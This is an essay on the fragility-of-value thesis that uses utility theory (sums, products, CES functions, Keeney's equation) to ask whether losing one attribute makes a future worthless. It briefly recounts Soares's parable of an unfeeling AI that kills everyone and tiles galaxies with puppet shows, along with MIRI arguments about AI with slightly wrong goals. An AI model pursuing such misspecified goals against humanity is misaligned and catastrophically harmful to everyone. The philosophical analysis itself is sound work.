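# Is the value of the future a sum or a product? The fragility of value argument and complementary goods

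## What the fragility argument claims

The fragility of value thesis holds that human values have many parts, and that a long-run future lacking just one of certain parts would be worth almost nothing, however well it did on the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the thesis forward in *Value is Fragile*, an essay published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 29 January 2009. Yudkowsky was explaining why a powerful AI with nearly the right goals might still ruin everything, and most later discussion has treated the thesis as a step in that explanation. But the thesis also includes the claim that the value of a future is not simply the sum of the goods in it, which has nothing to do with AI.

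### The essay and its three cases

Yudkowsky claims that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. These include "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. The future need not look human. Yudkowsky is happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and goals no one alive today could understand, and says this is what the future looks like if things go right. If the inheritance fails, he thinks the likely result is something dull, "whose loss you wouldn't mourn".

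Three imagined minds carry the point. Each holds nearly everything that people value and lacks one item.

One mind lacks boredom, so it finds a single, highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, met the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The last mind values everything except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible, but holds that a universe without a witness "might as well not be".

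In the cases of the false discovery and the unfelt discovery, the feeling and the discovery are each worth about nothing without the other. Yet Yudkowsky says that a mind pursuing both would make a good future. If each good contributed value separately, the two together would still be worth about nothing.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow will. An attribute is one dimension of value, such as novelty or happiness, that an outcome can have more or less of. Strictly, the conclusion requires only two attributes whose loss would each be ruinous, even if people value a hundred other things whose loss would matter little. His cases also concern goods that a mind leaves out completely. Apart from a passing remark about values "disturbed in the wrong dimension", the essay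 does not discuss a mind that cares about novelty somewhat less than people do.

Later versions make a stronger claim. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) compares a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct. Dialling that number does not reach somebody 90% similar to the person you meant to call. It then describes aliens who feel boredom, but much less than we do, and who might spend most of their computing power on one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. The phone number comparison is misleading because every digit is essential, whereas the 2009 wording expressly allowed for inessential values.

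In the essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes an even stronger remark, in which Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that value "falls off rapidly" as one begins to mutate it. This is a claim about small errors in general, and the three cases give it little support because, as Carlsmith notes (crediting the researcher Katja Grace), they are quite specific ways of being slightly different.

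### The short list, and the 2025 version

Earlier in January 2009, in *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky tried to name the attributes that matter most. Yudkowsky called this "a fool's errand" but named sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and argued that if you lose any one of them, "you lose most of the expected value of the Future". Conversely, if an alien species evolved just these few things, "we might even want to be friends". Yudkowsky therefore thought at the time that a few attributes might contribute much to a worthwhile future, provided that none of them was missing. The later essay again includes boredom and consciousness, but replaces sympathy with concern for real objects.

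Yudkowsky values boredom but allows for some repetition, since nobody needs to tire of breathing or of changing their beliefs in the light of evidence. The value lies in a steady supply of novelty at a level between these two, where an activity teaches something one did not already know, so merely recolouring the pixels in a video game does not count.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restate the point in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of the online resources for their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By a valuable future they mean one that is valuable in a "broad cosmopolitan sense", with room for weird and wondrous alien civilisations, and they expect a superintelligent AI not to produce one. The page includes a parable that Soares wrote in 2023, in which an AI engineer takes comfort that an AI's values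 will at least be complex. The AI, which feels nothing, then kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that have no audience. In these shows, vaguely human-shaped figures dance and no two of their utterances are alike.

This is the 2009 case of the mind without experience, made clearer by giving the puppet shows a lot of variety. If variety added value on its own, galaxies full of varied puppet shows should be worth something, but Soares plainly expects the reader to feel that they are worth nothing.

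### Three claims that travel together

*Value is Fragile* moves quickly between different sorts of assertion, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

The fragility argument includes a claim about how an outcome's attributes combine to determine its value, and in particular how good an outcome is if it is rich in every attribute but one. This claim is only about evaluation, so the outcome's value would be the same if it had come about by accident.

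The fragility argument includes the claim that an agent that gives no weight to an attribute will drive it down to almost nothing, rather than leave it at some middling level. Yudkowsky argues that most agents maximising some quantity would explore only as long as exploring helped them maximise it, and would then use the best method they had found again and again. Carlsmith reconstructs a more general argument that two measures of value that agree on familiar outcomes diverge when somebody searches very hard through unfamiliar ones.

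Another claim, about likelihood, is that an AI's goals will in fact omit something essential. MIRI's list partly separates this claim from fragility. It lists fragility apart from the theses that almost any goals can go with great intelligence and that human values take a very long description, both of which are about how easily a mind could end up with the wrong goals. The 2025 material also relies heavily on likelihood. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares call caring about people in the right way "a narrow target", and the introduction to their *Resources for Chapter 5* adds that AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount".

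Much of the public argument is about likelihood. The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) and objected that its reasoning applies to our own descendants too. If we can predict so little from a mind's training or selection about what it will later want, then our changed descendants should also turn out joyless and murderous. Hanson also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds. These are serious objections to a forecast, but they don't settle how values combine. Hanson could be right on both counts, and a universe of discoveries that no one feels might still be worthless.

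The expected loss from omitting something from an AI's goals can depend heavily on how the attributes of value combine. As a made-up example, suppose that the future's value has ten equally weighted attributes, and that there is a 50% chance that an AI's goals omit one of them. If so, the AI would reduce that attribute to zero and leave the others at their best. If the attributes add up, the expected loss is half of one tenth, or 5%. If losing that attribute makes the others worthless, the expected loss is 50%. Both versions make the same assumptions about optimisation and likelihood. This report is about how attributes combine, and it discusses the other two claims where they bear on that.

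### Some terms, with a flat to let

Someone choosing a flat might consider attributes such as size, quiet, a balcony and afternoon sun. A *value function* gives each flat a number for how good it is. Here we can use the highest monthly rent this tenant would pay. If a cellar raises that rent by £40 and fast internet raises it by £30, each regardless of whether the flat has the other, then value is *additive* for that pair, meaning the total is a sum of separate contributions.

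The value of a balcony, by contrast, depends on whether the flat gets sun. A balcony on the shady side of the building adds £10 to the rent the tenant would pay, and sun without a balcony adds £20, but the two together add £80. Balcony and sun are *complements*, meaning each is worth more when the other is present. A washing machine and a laundrette downstairs are *substitutes*, meaning one can stand in for the other. The machine alone adds £50 and the laundrette alone £30, but together they add only £55, because the tenant has only so much washing to do. Without running water, the tenant would not take the flat at any rent, even if it had a balcony.

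One tenant's preferences contain all of these patterns, which suggests that whether the values of goods add together depends on which goods they are, and perhaps on how much of each there already is.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) give an example closer to the subject: a person for whom everything is going well, including health, friendships and money, except for severe depression or chronic pain. They suggest that this person's wellbeing might be much closer to that of the median life than to that of the best lives. If so, one bad factor removes much of the value the good ones would otherwise have added. But the person's wellbeing falls towards the median, not to zero, so goods can be strong complements without value being fragile in Yudkowsky's sense.

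### What "almost nothing" is measured against

Saying that a future has lost 99% of its value presupposes a scale with a meaningful zero. For example, a day at 10°C is not twice as warm as a day at 5°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention and the ratio changes in Fahrenheit. "Almost nothing of worth" is also a statement about a ratio, so it needs a meaningful zero as well as a unit. Yudkowsky supplies this zero only by implying that a future whose loss nobody would mourn is about as good as no future at all.

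Moorhouse and MacAskill make this explicit. They give extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, the value 0. They give the best feasible future the value 1, and define it as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. Gambles fix everything in between. For any future F, find the probability *p* at which F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance *p* of the best feasible future and chance 1 − *p* of extinction. Then

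v(F) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

The method depends on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Suppose that a ranking of gambles is complete (it compares any two), transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C) and continuous (a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed), and that mixing two gambles with the same third one never reverses their order. Then each outcome can be given a number so that the better gamble always has the higher expected number. The ranking determines these numbers apart from the zero and unit, which the method sets by giving extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that not every moral view meets these conditions. Some views hold that certain outcomes cannot be compared.

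On this scale, the fragility thesis is demanding. If endless replay of one perfect experience is worth less than 0.001, then it is right to give up a guarantee of that future for a 1 in 1,000 chance of the best future and a 999 in 1,000 chance of extinction. Some people will readily accept that trade, but others will not. Carlsmith reports that a decent number of people, including several friends, endorse values on which futures without boredom or without contact with reality are fine. They might change their minds on reflection, but nobody has shown that they would. A value function must represent either someone's values or what is really good, and how close the three cases come to zero may depend on which it represents.

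Much milder cases raise the same difficulty. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who are free to do almost anything that harms no one, with no war and hardly any animal suffering. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, rating this utopia below 0.5 means preferring a coin toss between those two outcomes. They concede that this rating is not intuitively obvious, but they argue that most futures, including some that look wonderful, do fall below 0.5.

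Extinction has to be specified more precisely before it can serve as the zero point. A violent extinction is worse than a painless one, and extinction after a billion pleasant years is not a zero in any ordinary sense. Extinction soon would also kill everyone now alive, so a person might refuse the gamble for their sake rather than because of anything in the far future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a shorter statement of the same argument, largely avoids this complication by placing the extinction a few hundred years off.

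In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one as barren or hollow. Our own world, even with all the harm and pain removed, might score just as low on this scale, and the joy and freedom in it would still be real. If the best feasible future is good enough, almost every other future scores close to zero. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about a future without boredom, or without anyone to experience it, which is that its loss would be nothing to mourn. Defending this claim requires showing that such a future would be hardly better than extinction even when measured in a much smaller unit than the best feasible future, such as the value of the world today.

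## Three readings: necessary conditions, complements and sums

Each of the three minds in *Value is Fragile* lacks one attribute: novelty, contact with real things, or subjective experience. We can score a future on each attribute from 0 (none) to 1 (the best feasible level) and list the scores in that order. Then (1, 1, 0) represents a future full of new and genuine discoveries that nobody experiences. Its value depends on the rule that combines the three scores into a single number.

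If the attributes contribute separately, value is a sum. The simplest case is the mean:

V = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / 3

If the attributes are complements, each is worth more when the others are present. The product has this property:

V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃

If the attributes are necessary conditions, a future that lacks any one of them is worth nothing. One way to write this is the minimum, V = min(x₁, x₂, x₃), which makes a future only as good as its worst attribute. Another is a gate, which gives the mean if every attribute reaches some threshold and zero otherwise. The threshold here is 0.2, chosen only for illustration.

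Jan Dul developed a statistical method for finding necessary conditions in data. In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, Dul (2026) calls a condition necessary if no other factor can compensate for its absence or for too low a level of it. A student without a high school diploma will not get into university, however motivated, but the diploma alone does not guarantee admission. Dul also allows for necessity in degree, where a certain level of the outcome requires a certain level of the condition. The gate resembles the diploma. The minimum is a case of necessity in degree, because a future needs at least 0.6 of every attribute to be worth 0.6. The product is another case, because it is never higher than the lowest level in the list. The product therefore belongs to two of the three readings.

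### Five futures under four rules

| Future | Mean | Product | Minimum | Gate at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out one attribute removes a third of the value under the mean and all of it under the other three rules. Those three differ for milder faults. Halving one attribute removes half the value under the product and the minimum, but only a sixth under the gate. A 10% shortfall in every attribute removes 27% of the value under the product and 10% under the other rules. With ten attributes instead of three, the same shortfall would remove 65% under the product and still only 10% under the minimum. So a value function can be fragile when an attribute is missing but quite robust to small errors.

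*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) is a well-known use of the product in economics. It models production as many tasks, and workers must complete all of them successfully for the good to have its full value. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather at launch made its O-rings malfunction. In the model, a worker's skill is the probability of completing a task successfully. If ten workers each have a 90% chance of success, independently of one another, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time.

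The model gives less support than it may seem for valuing futures as a product. In the model, 0.9 is a chance of complete success, and the product is an average over shuttles that fly and shuttles that explode. A future with 90% of the best level of novelty is different from one with a 10% chance of having none. Kremer also mentions that garments with slight imperfections sell at half price, so a shirt needs a flawless seam to sell at full price but still has some value without one.

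Multiplying also has odd effects when one attribute is already very low. An example is the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per head. In 2010 the agency replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with the geometric mean (the cube root of their product), because the arithmetic mean treats them as perfect substitutes. The economist Martin Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would now offset the loss of a year of life in the index. It was about $9,000 per person per year in the richest countries but 51 cents in Zimbabwe, the poorest, where income was so near the bottom of the index's scale that a few cents made a large proportional difference. The switch, probably unintentionally, lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight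 of 169 countries.

Under the product, the futures (1, 1, 0.01) and (1, 0.5, 0.02) are equally good, so raising experience from 1% to 2% of its best level makes up for losing half of all contact with reality. Under the mean, the same increase would make up for losing only 1% of that contact. Someone who finds the first trade absurd has a reason to doubt the product, but can still believe that some attributes are necessary.

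### Complements without fragility

It is tempting to argue that because the goods in a life or a civilisation enhance one another, losing any of them must be ruinous. This does not follow, and a family of rules that economists use shows why. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (2024) gives its general form, which for three attributes is

V = (α₁x₁^ρ + α₂x₂^ρ + α₃x₃^ρ)^(κ/ρ)

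The αs are weights, all one third here, and κ is 1 for now. The parameter ρ is at most 1 and determines how easily one attribute can replace another. Economists usually report this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ = 1, the elasticity is infinite and the rule is the mean. As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the rule becomes the geometric mean, also known as the Cobb–Douglas form. As ρ approaches −∞, the elasticity approaches 0 and the rule becomes the minimum.

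When one of the three attributes is missing and the other two stay at 1, the value depends on ρ. If ρ is positive, the missing attribute adds 0 inside the brackets and the value is (2/3)^(1/ρ). At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 1/2, so the value is (2/3)² = 4/9, or about 44%. If ρ is negative, the missing attribute's term grows without limit as its level approaches zero, and the negative outer power brings the value down to zero. The geometric mean is also zero, because one of its factors is zero.

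| Elasticity | Value left without one of three attributes | Value left without one of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite (the mean) | 67% | 90% |
| 5 | 60% | 88% |
| 2 | 44% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 73% |
| 1.1 | 1% | 31% |
| 1 or below | 0% | 0% |

At every finite elasticity in the table, each attribute is worth more when the others are present, just as the balcony is worth more in a flat that gets sun. Economists often call goods with an elasticity above 1 substitutes, which is confusing here because such goods still enhance one another, though not enough for the loss of one to destroy all the value. With ten attributes and an elasticity of 2, losing one reduces value by 19%, which is serious but nowhere near Yudkowsky's "null". Evidence that two goods are complements therefore does not show that value is fragile unless it also shows that the elasticity is about 1 or lower, or that some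 other kind of necessary condition applies.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, losing an attribute completely does much more damage than almost losing it. With ten equally weighted attributes, value is their geometric mean, which is zero if one attribute is missing. If that attribute is instead at a thousandth of its best level and the others are at their best, half the value remains. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same reduction leaves only about 1%. Both rules make each attribute strictly necessary, but an agent that almost eliminates one could do very different amounts of damage under them.

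This family also shows why the product penalizes small errors so heavily. With κ = 1, the future (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) is worth 0.9 at every elasticity. The product is the cube of the geometric mean, which corresponds to κ = 3, and cubing lowers 0.9 to 0.73. *Scalarization via utility functions* allows κ only up to 1. The geometric mean and the product rank all futures identically, so only choices involving gambles can distinguish them.

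### Two ruinous losses cannot fit a simple sum

In a sum, no choice of weights can make two different losses each remove most of the value. This holds even if a defender of sums rejects the equal weights behind the mean in the table, as they could by arguing that experience matters far more than novelty.

Suppose that

V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

where each contribution depends only on the level of its own attribute. Suppose that an absent attribute contributes 0, that no contribution is ever negative, and that in the best future the contributions w₁, w₂, …, wₙ sum to 1. Removing attribute *i* from the best future, and changing nothing else, leaves 1 − wᵢ. The loss is exactly wᵢ. If two attributes each cost more than half when lost, their contributions alone sum to more than 1, so the remaining contributions must sum to less than 0. This contradicts the assumption that none of them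 is negative. So at most one attribute can cost more than half.

The same reasoning shows that all the separate losses must add up to exactly 100%, so there also cannot be three losses of more than a third each. Yudkowsky's three cases, at nearly 100% each, add up to nearly 300%. The proof uses only the difference between having none of an attribute and having the best level of it, so it still holds if the first traces of novelty matter much more than the last. It also holds if people value a hundred other things, because that would leave less value for these three to share.

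To refute this kind of sum, a person only needs to judge that two of the three futures have each lost more than half of the best future's value. They need not agree that any of the three is worthless.

### The sum that escapes, and its price

The proof depends on the assumption that no contribution is negative. Without it, there is a sum that makes every one of the three losses total:

V = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2

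This rule is still additive. Each attribute contributes its level minus two thirds, so it contributes a third at its best and minus two thirds when absent. The best future scores 1, and a future that lacks one attribute scores 0. Halving one attribute leaves 0.5, and a 10% shortfall in all three leaves 0.7. The product gives the same scores for the first three futures and 0.73 for the last. Someone who had thought only about single losses and small errors could hardly tell the two rules apart.

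The product and the shifted sum differ when a future loses two attributes. For (1, 0, 0), the product is still 0, but the shifted sum is −1, which is as far below extinction as the best feasible future is above it.

Suppose that two futures are worth nothing. In one, a mind solves the same real problem forever with undiminished delight, so novelty is missing. In the other, a machine that feels nothing solves an endless series of new problems, so experience is missing. Now take a machine that feels nothing and solves the same problem forever. Under the shifted sum, this machine is so much worse than extinction that a person with these values would choose certain extinction over a gamble with a 49% chance of the best feasible future and a 51% chance of the machine. It is hard to see why anyone would, since the machine harms nobody. Under the product, the machine is no worse than extinction,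 so even a slim chance of the best future makes the gamble worth taking.

The shifted sum may fit other attributes better. If one of them is freedom from pain, a future without it could easily be worse than extinction, and removing a second protection against suffering could make it worse still. So the escape may succeed for some attributes, but it seems to fail for novelty and experience, because it is unclear whom repetition would harm once nobody is there.

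### Measuring the interaction

The *interaction contrast* turns this comparison into a number. For two attributes A and B, with everything else held fixed, it is

V(both) − V(A only) − V(B only) + V(neither)

Epidemiologists use the same quantity to test whether two causes of a disease reinforce each other. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the contrast is zero if and only if the effects are additive, positive if the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects, and negative if it is smaller. If losing either attribute alone leaves a future worth nothing, the two middle terms are zero and the contrast is 1 + V(neither). The contrast is then 1 if losing both attributes is worth the same as extinction, but 0 if losing both is worth −1, in which case the value of the future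 is still a sum.

| Rule | Lose one | Lose two | Contrast, total losses | Contrast, half losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted sum | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gate at 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows the results of halving the attributes instead of removing them, which distinguishes three rules that can't be told apart by removing attributes entirely. Above its threshold the gate is a mean, so someone who studied only choices between reasonably balanced futures would conclude that value is additive and wouldn't learn that a missing attribute could reduce it to zero.

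The contrast depends on the scale of measurement. In one of the cases that Hu and colleagues simulate, one factor multiplies the odds of a disease by 4, another by 5, and both together by 20. If the effects were additive, both together would multiply the odds by 4 + 5 − 1 = 8, so the contrast is 20 − 8 = 12. But *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* also describes a multiplicative measure, the combined ratio divided by the product of the separate ratios. Here that is 20/(4 × 5) = 1, which means no interaction. Conversely, applying a curved scale to additive data creates interactions, as *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* points out for genes and environments.

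The gambles described earlier fix the scale for the value of futures, except for its zero and its unit. Changing the unit rescales the contrast but doesn't change its sign. Moving the zero has no effect on the contrast, because a constant added to all four values cancels out. People who disagree about whether extinction is the right zero can therefore still agree on whether two attributes are complements.

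If value is a product, adding novelty improves a future that somebody experiences but not one that nobody experiences. This feature does not depend on the scale, because stretching the scale can change the size of an improvement but cannot turn a tie into an improvement.

### Can a longer list of attributes save the sum?

In *Is value additive?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends additivity against cases of this kind. He likes cycling and likes music, but not both at once. He explains that he also cares about being able to focus, so the original list of attributes was incomplete. In general, when two attributes seem to interact, he recommends revising the list until the value of the whole is again a sum. His main constraint is separability, which means that if swapping one component for another improves one outcome, the same swap should improve every outcome. When it does not, he concludes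 that something is missing from the description.

The unfelt discovery and the false one could both be missing the same item, *felt, genuine discovery*. If nearly all the value lies in that item, losing either the feeling or the discovery costs nearly everything, and losing both costs hardly any more. The proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that a future can lose one item on the list and keep the rest, and here either loss also removes the combined item. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that additivity matters only where, roughly, wholes and parts can both exist independently, and felt discovery cannot exist without feeling and discovery.

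But this keeps the word "additive" while giving up the claim that the attributes contribute separately. The values of all the futures are the same as before, and the interaction contrast between feeling and discovery is still close to 1. Schwarz acknowledges that the hypothesis fits any assignment of values to complete outcomes, because as a last resort one can treat the complete outcome as the only thing of value. He offers it as a constraint on how to think about value, so it doesn't predict what happens when two attributes are lost. To infer from additivity that one omission is tolerable, one needs the stronger claim that the sum holds for the attributes an agent might actually leave out.

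Whether a condition is necessary also depends on how it is described. *Theory*, a chapter from a guide to necessary condition analysis, recommends trying to imagine the outcome without the condition. One can imagine an apple pie without green apples and one without red apples, so neither kind is necessary, but apples are. Likewise, someone who can imagine a good future without novelty may still think it requires something broader, of which novelty is one form.

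### What the 2009 wording supports

Yudkowsky writes that there is more than one dimension of value "where if just that one thing is lost, the Future becomes null". Read literally, this describes necessary conditions, which rules out both the mean and complements with an elasticity of 2. Since he adds that not every loss would be ruinous, the best match is a mixed rule, with a few necessary attributes and many ordinary ones. For example, value could be the product of three attributes multiplied by the mean of seven others. Losing one of the seven would then reduce value by a seventh, while losing one of the three would reduce it to zero.

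The essay never considers a future that lacks exactly two of the essential attributes, so it does not directly exclude the shifted sum. But it does describe a universe that lacks all of them, one tiled with paperclips. The shifted sum would give this universe −2, far worse than extinction, but Yudkowsky calls the universe "seriously valueless" and says that it would not be terrifying, just pointless. If so, and if adding one of these attributes never makes a future worse, then a future that lacks two of them is at least as good as one that lacks them all and at most as good as one that lacks only one. Both of those are worth about nothing, so a future that lacks two is too, as the product, the minimum and the gate all imply.

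The essay gives no way to choose among the three readings. Yudkowsky writes that the values steering the future will shatter if you "touch too hard", which may suggest a threshold, but the phrase is a metaphor and doesn't specify where the threshold would be.

Later summaries define fragility more weakly. In the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, it means that if a few of the rules behind our values go missing, most people today might find the resulting future unacceptable. A future can be unacceptable without being worthless, so even the mean could satisfy this definition if most people would reject a future worth two thirds of the best one. The 2009 wording is stricter about omissions, but it does not specify whether a future with 90% of every essential attribute would be worth 90% of the best one, 73%, or much less.

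## When preferences can be written as a sum or a product

It is easier to propose a rule for combining attributes than to show that a person's values follow it. Multi-attribute utility theory, which economists and decision analysts developed mainly between 1960 and 1980, gives conditions under which they do. Each condition is about choices one could offer the person, and limits the form their value function can take.

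### Trade-offs between sure outcomes

A group of attributes is *preferentially independent* of the others if a person's preferences over the group do not depend on the levels of the others. The textbook chapter *Separability* describes a flat-hunter whose preferences violate this condition. At a rent of £500, they prefer a 50 m² flat in the centre to a 40 m² flat by the beach, but at £400 they prefer the beach flat. They may still prefer lower rent to higher in every case, so checking one attribute at a time would not reveal the violation.

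The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that when a ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and at least three attributes matter, a sum can represent it if and only if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. In 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman showed that if two overlapping groups meet this condition, so do their union and their overlap. With ten attributes, it is therefore enough to check nine overlapping pairs instead of more than a thousand groups.

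Choices between sure outcomes can therefore rule out several of the rules discussed so far. The minimum breaks the condition. With experience at 0.3, the futures (0.5, 0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) both score 0.3, but raising experience to 1 in both makes the second better. The gate also breaks it, since nothing else matters once one attribute is below the threshold. The mixed rule that seemed to match Yudkowsky's wording best, which multiplies three essential attributes by the mean of seven ordinary ones, breaks it too. Under that rule, how much of an essential attribute is worth giving up for more of an ordinary one depends on the levels of the other ordinary ones.

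The mean meets the condition, and so does the product as long as every amount is positive.

### Keeney's equation

The next condition, *utility independence*, holds for an attribute if a person's preferences among gambles on that attribute alone do not depend on the levels of the others. Someone might prefer a guaranteed middling level of novelty to a coin toss between very little and the best level. If novelty is utility independent of the other attributes, they will make the same choice whether the future is happy or miserable.

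Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, worked out what follows from this and later wrote the standard book on the subject with Howard Raiffa. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, states the result for three or more attributes. If one attribute is utility independent of the others, and each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest, then utility is either a sum or a product of a particular kind. One equation covers both:

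1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁u₁) × (1 + K·k₂u₂) × … × (1 + K·kₙuₙ)

Here u is the utility of the whole outcome, from 0 when every attribute is at its worst to 1 when every attribute is at its best. Each uᵢ scores one attribute by itself, also from 0 to 1. The constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome with attribute *i* at its best and all the others at their worst. K measures the interaction, and the kᵢ determine it, because the equation has to hold for the best outcome:

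1 + K = (1 + K·k₁) × (1 + K·k₂) × … × (1 + K·kₙ)

If the kᵢ sum to 1, K is 0 and utility is simply k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ.

It is easiest to see where the equation comes from with two attributes. If each is utility independent of the other, then changing one can only shift and stretch the utility of the other. That leaves room for two separate contributions and one term in which they multiply, as Keeney proved in *Quasi‐separable utility functions* (1968):

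u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K·k₁k₂·u₁u₂

Multiplying this by K and adding 1 gives the product above. When both attributes are at their best, it gives K·k₁k₂ = 1 − k₁ − k₂, where the right-hand side is the interaction contrast.

We can treat the tenant's rent offers for the flat from earlier as utilities. The balcony alone added £10, sun alone £20, and the two together £80. The kᵢ are therefore 1/8 and 1/4, which sum to 0.375, and K is 20. The washing machine alone added £50, the laundrette alone £30, and the two together £55. These kᵢ sum to about 1.45, and K is about −0.92. In general, K is positive if the kᵢ sum to less than 1, and lies between −1 and 0 if they sum to more than 1. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) proves that every pair of attributes are complements if K is positive and substitutes if K is negative.

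The word "every" excludes some preferences. A tenant who cares about all four things has one pair of complements and one pair of substitutes, so no single K can describe both. Bacchus and Grove (2013) explain in *Graphical models for preference and utility* that if each attribute is utility independent of the rest but larger groups are not, the result is a *multilinear* form, which may need a separate constant for each combination of attributes. Keeney reports that Yntema and Klem used this form, which required eight constants for three attributes, to model how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of a landing from cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel.

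### Three equal attributes

Suppose that novelty, contact with real things and experience matter equally, that a future with none of them is worth 0, and that a future with only one of them is worth 0.1. Then

1 + K = (1 + 0.1K)³

and K is about 15.4. Each attribute that is fully present multiplies 1 + K·u by about 2.54. The quantity therefore starts at 1 with no attributes and rises to 2.54 with one, 6.46 with two and 16.4 with all three. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 15.4 gives utilities of 0, 0.10, 0.35 and 1. Losing one attribute leaves about 35% of the value, roughly half as much as under the mean but far more than nothing.

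The table repeats the calculation for other starting values. The last column assumes that each uᵢ is proportional to the level of its attribute.

| Each attribute alone is worth | K | Left after losing one | Left with 90% of all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −0.76 | 81% | 94% |
| 33% | 0 | 67% | 90% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 51% | 86% |
| 10% | 15.4 | 35% | 82% |
| 1% | 850 | 10% | 75% |
| 0.24% | 7,900 | 5% | 74% |

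If losing one attribute leaves only 5% of the value, each attribute alone must be worth about 0.24%. When these numbers are small, the value left after one loss is roughly the square root of the value left after two. So someone who accepts the independence conditions and thinks a universe of unfelt discoveries keeps 5% of its value should think a universe of unfelt repetition keeps only about 0.24%. Someone who rates both universes at about 5% cannot be following Keeney's equation with three equal attributes.

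The equation cannot represent a strictly necessary condition. As the value of each attribute alone approaches 0, K grows without limit and utility approaches the plain product u₁ × u₂ × u₃. But the plain product breaks utility independence when an attribute is completely absent. Novelty adds nothing to a future that nobody experiences, so a person who prefers some gambles on novelty to others when the future is experienced becomes indifferent between them when it is not. In Bacchus and Grove's version of utility independence, the other attributes may multiply the utility of novelty by any positive factor, but the absence of a necessary condition multiplies it by zero. Yudkowsky's "almost nothing of worth" is therefore compatible with Keeney's equation, but his "null", taken literally, is only its limiting case.

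The standard theorem also assumes that every combination of attribute levels is possible. *Decomposition of utility functions on subsets of product sets* proves that the theorem needs two more conditions when some combinations are impossible. These conditions could matter here, because Yudkowsky did not know whether a mind could make discoveries without experiencing anything.

### What a ranking leaves out

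Debreu's theorem might seem to favour the additive side of the dispute. If a person's trade-offs between any attributes are independent of the rest, some sum reproduces all their choices between sure outcomes. But the same is true of someone whose values are a product, because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition:

log(x₁ × x₂ × x₃) = log x₁ + log x₂ + log x₃

The logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, so the product and the sum of logarithms rank all futures in the same order.

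Two people who would agree on every choice between certain futures can still differ greatly about how much a loss matters. Suppose that no attribute ever falls below a thousandth of its best level. The first person scores futures by the product x₁x₂x₃, and the second by 1 + log₁₀(x₁x₂x₃)/9. Both give the best future a score of 1, while the worst gets a billionth from the first person and 0 from the second. Now take (1, 1, 0.001), where experience has almost disappeared. The first person scores it 0.001, a loss of 99.9%, and the second scores it 0.67, a loss of a third.

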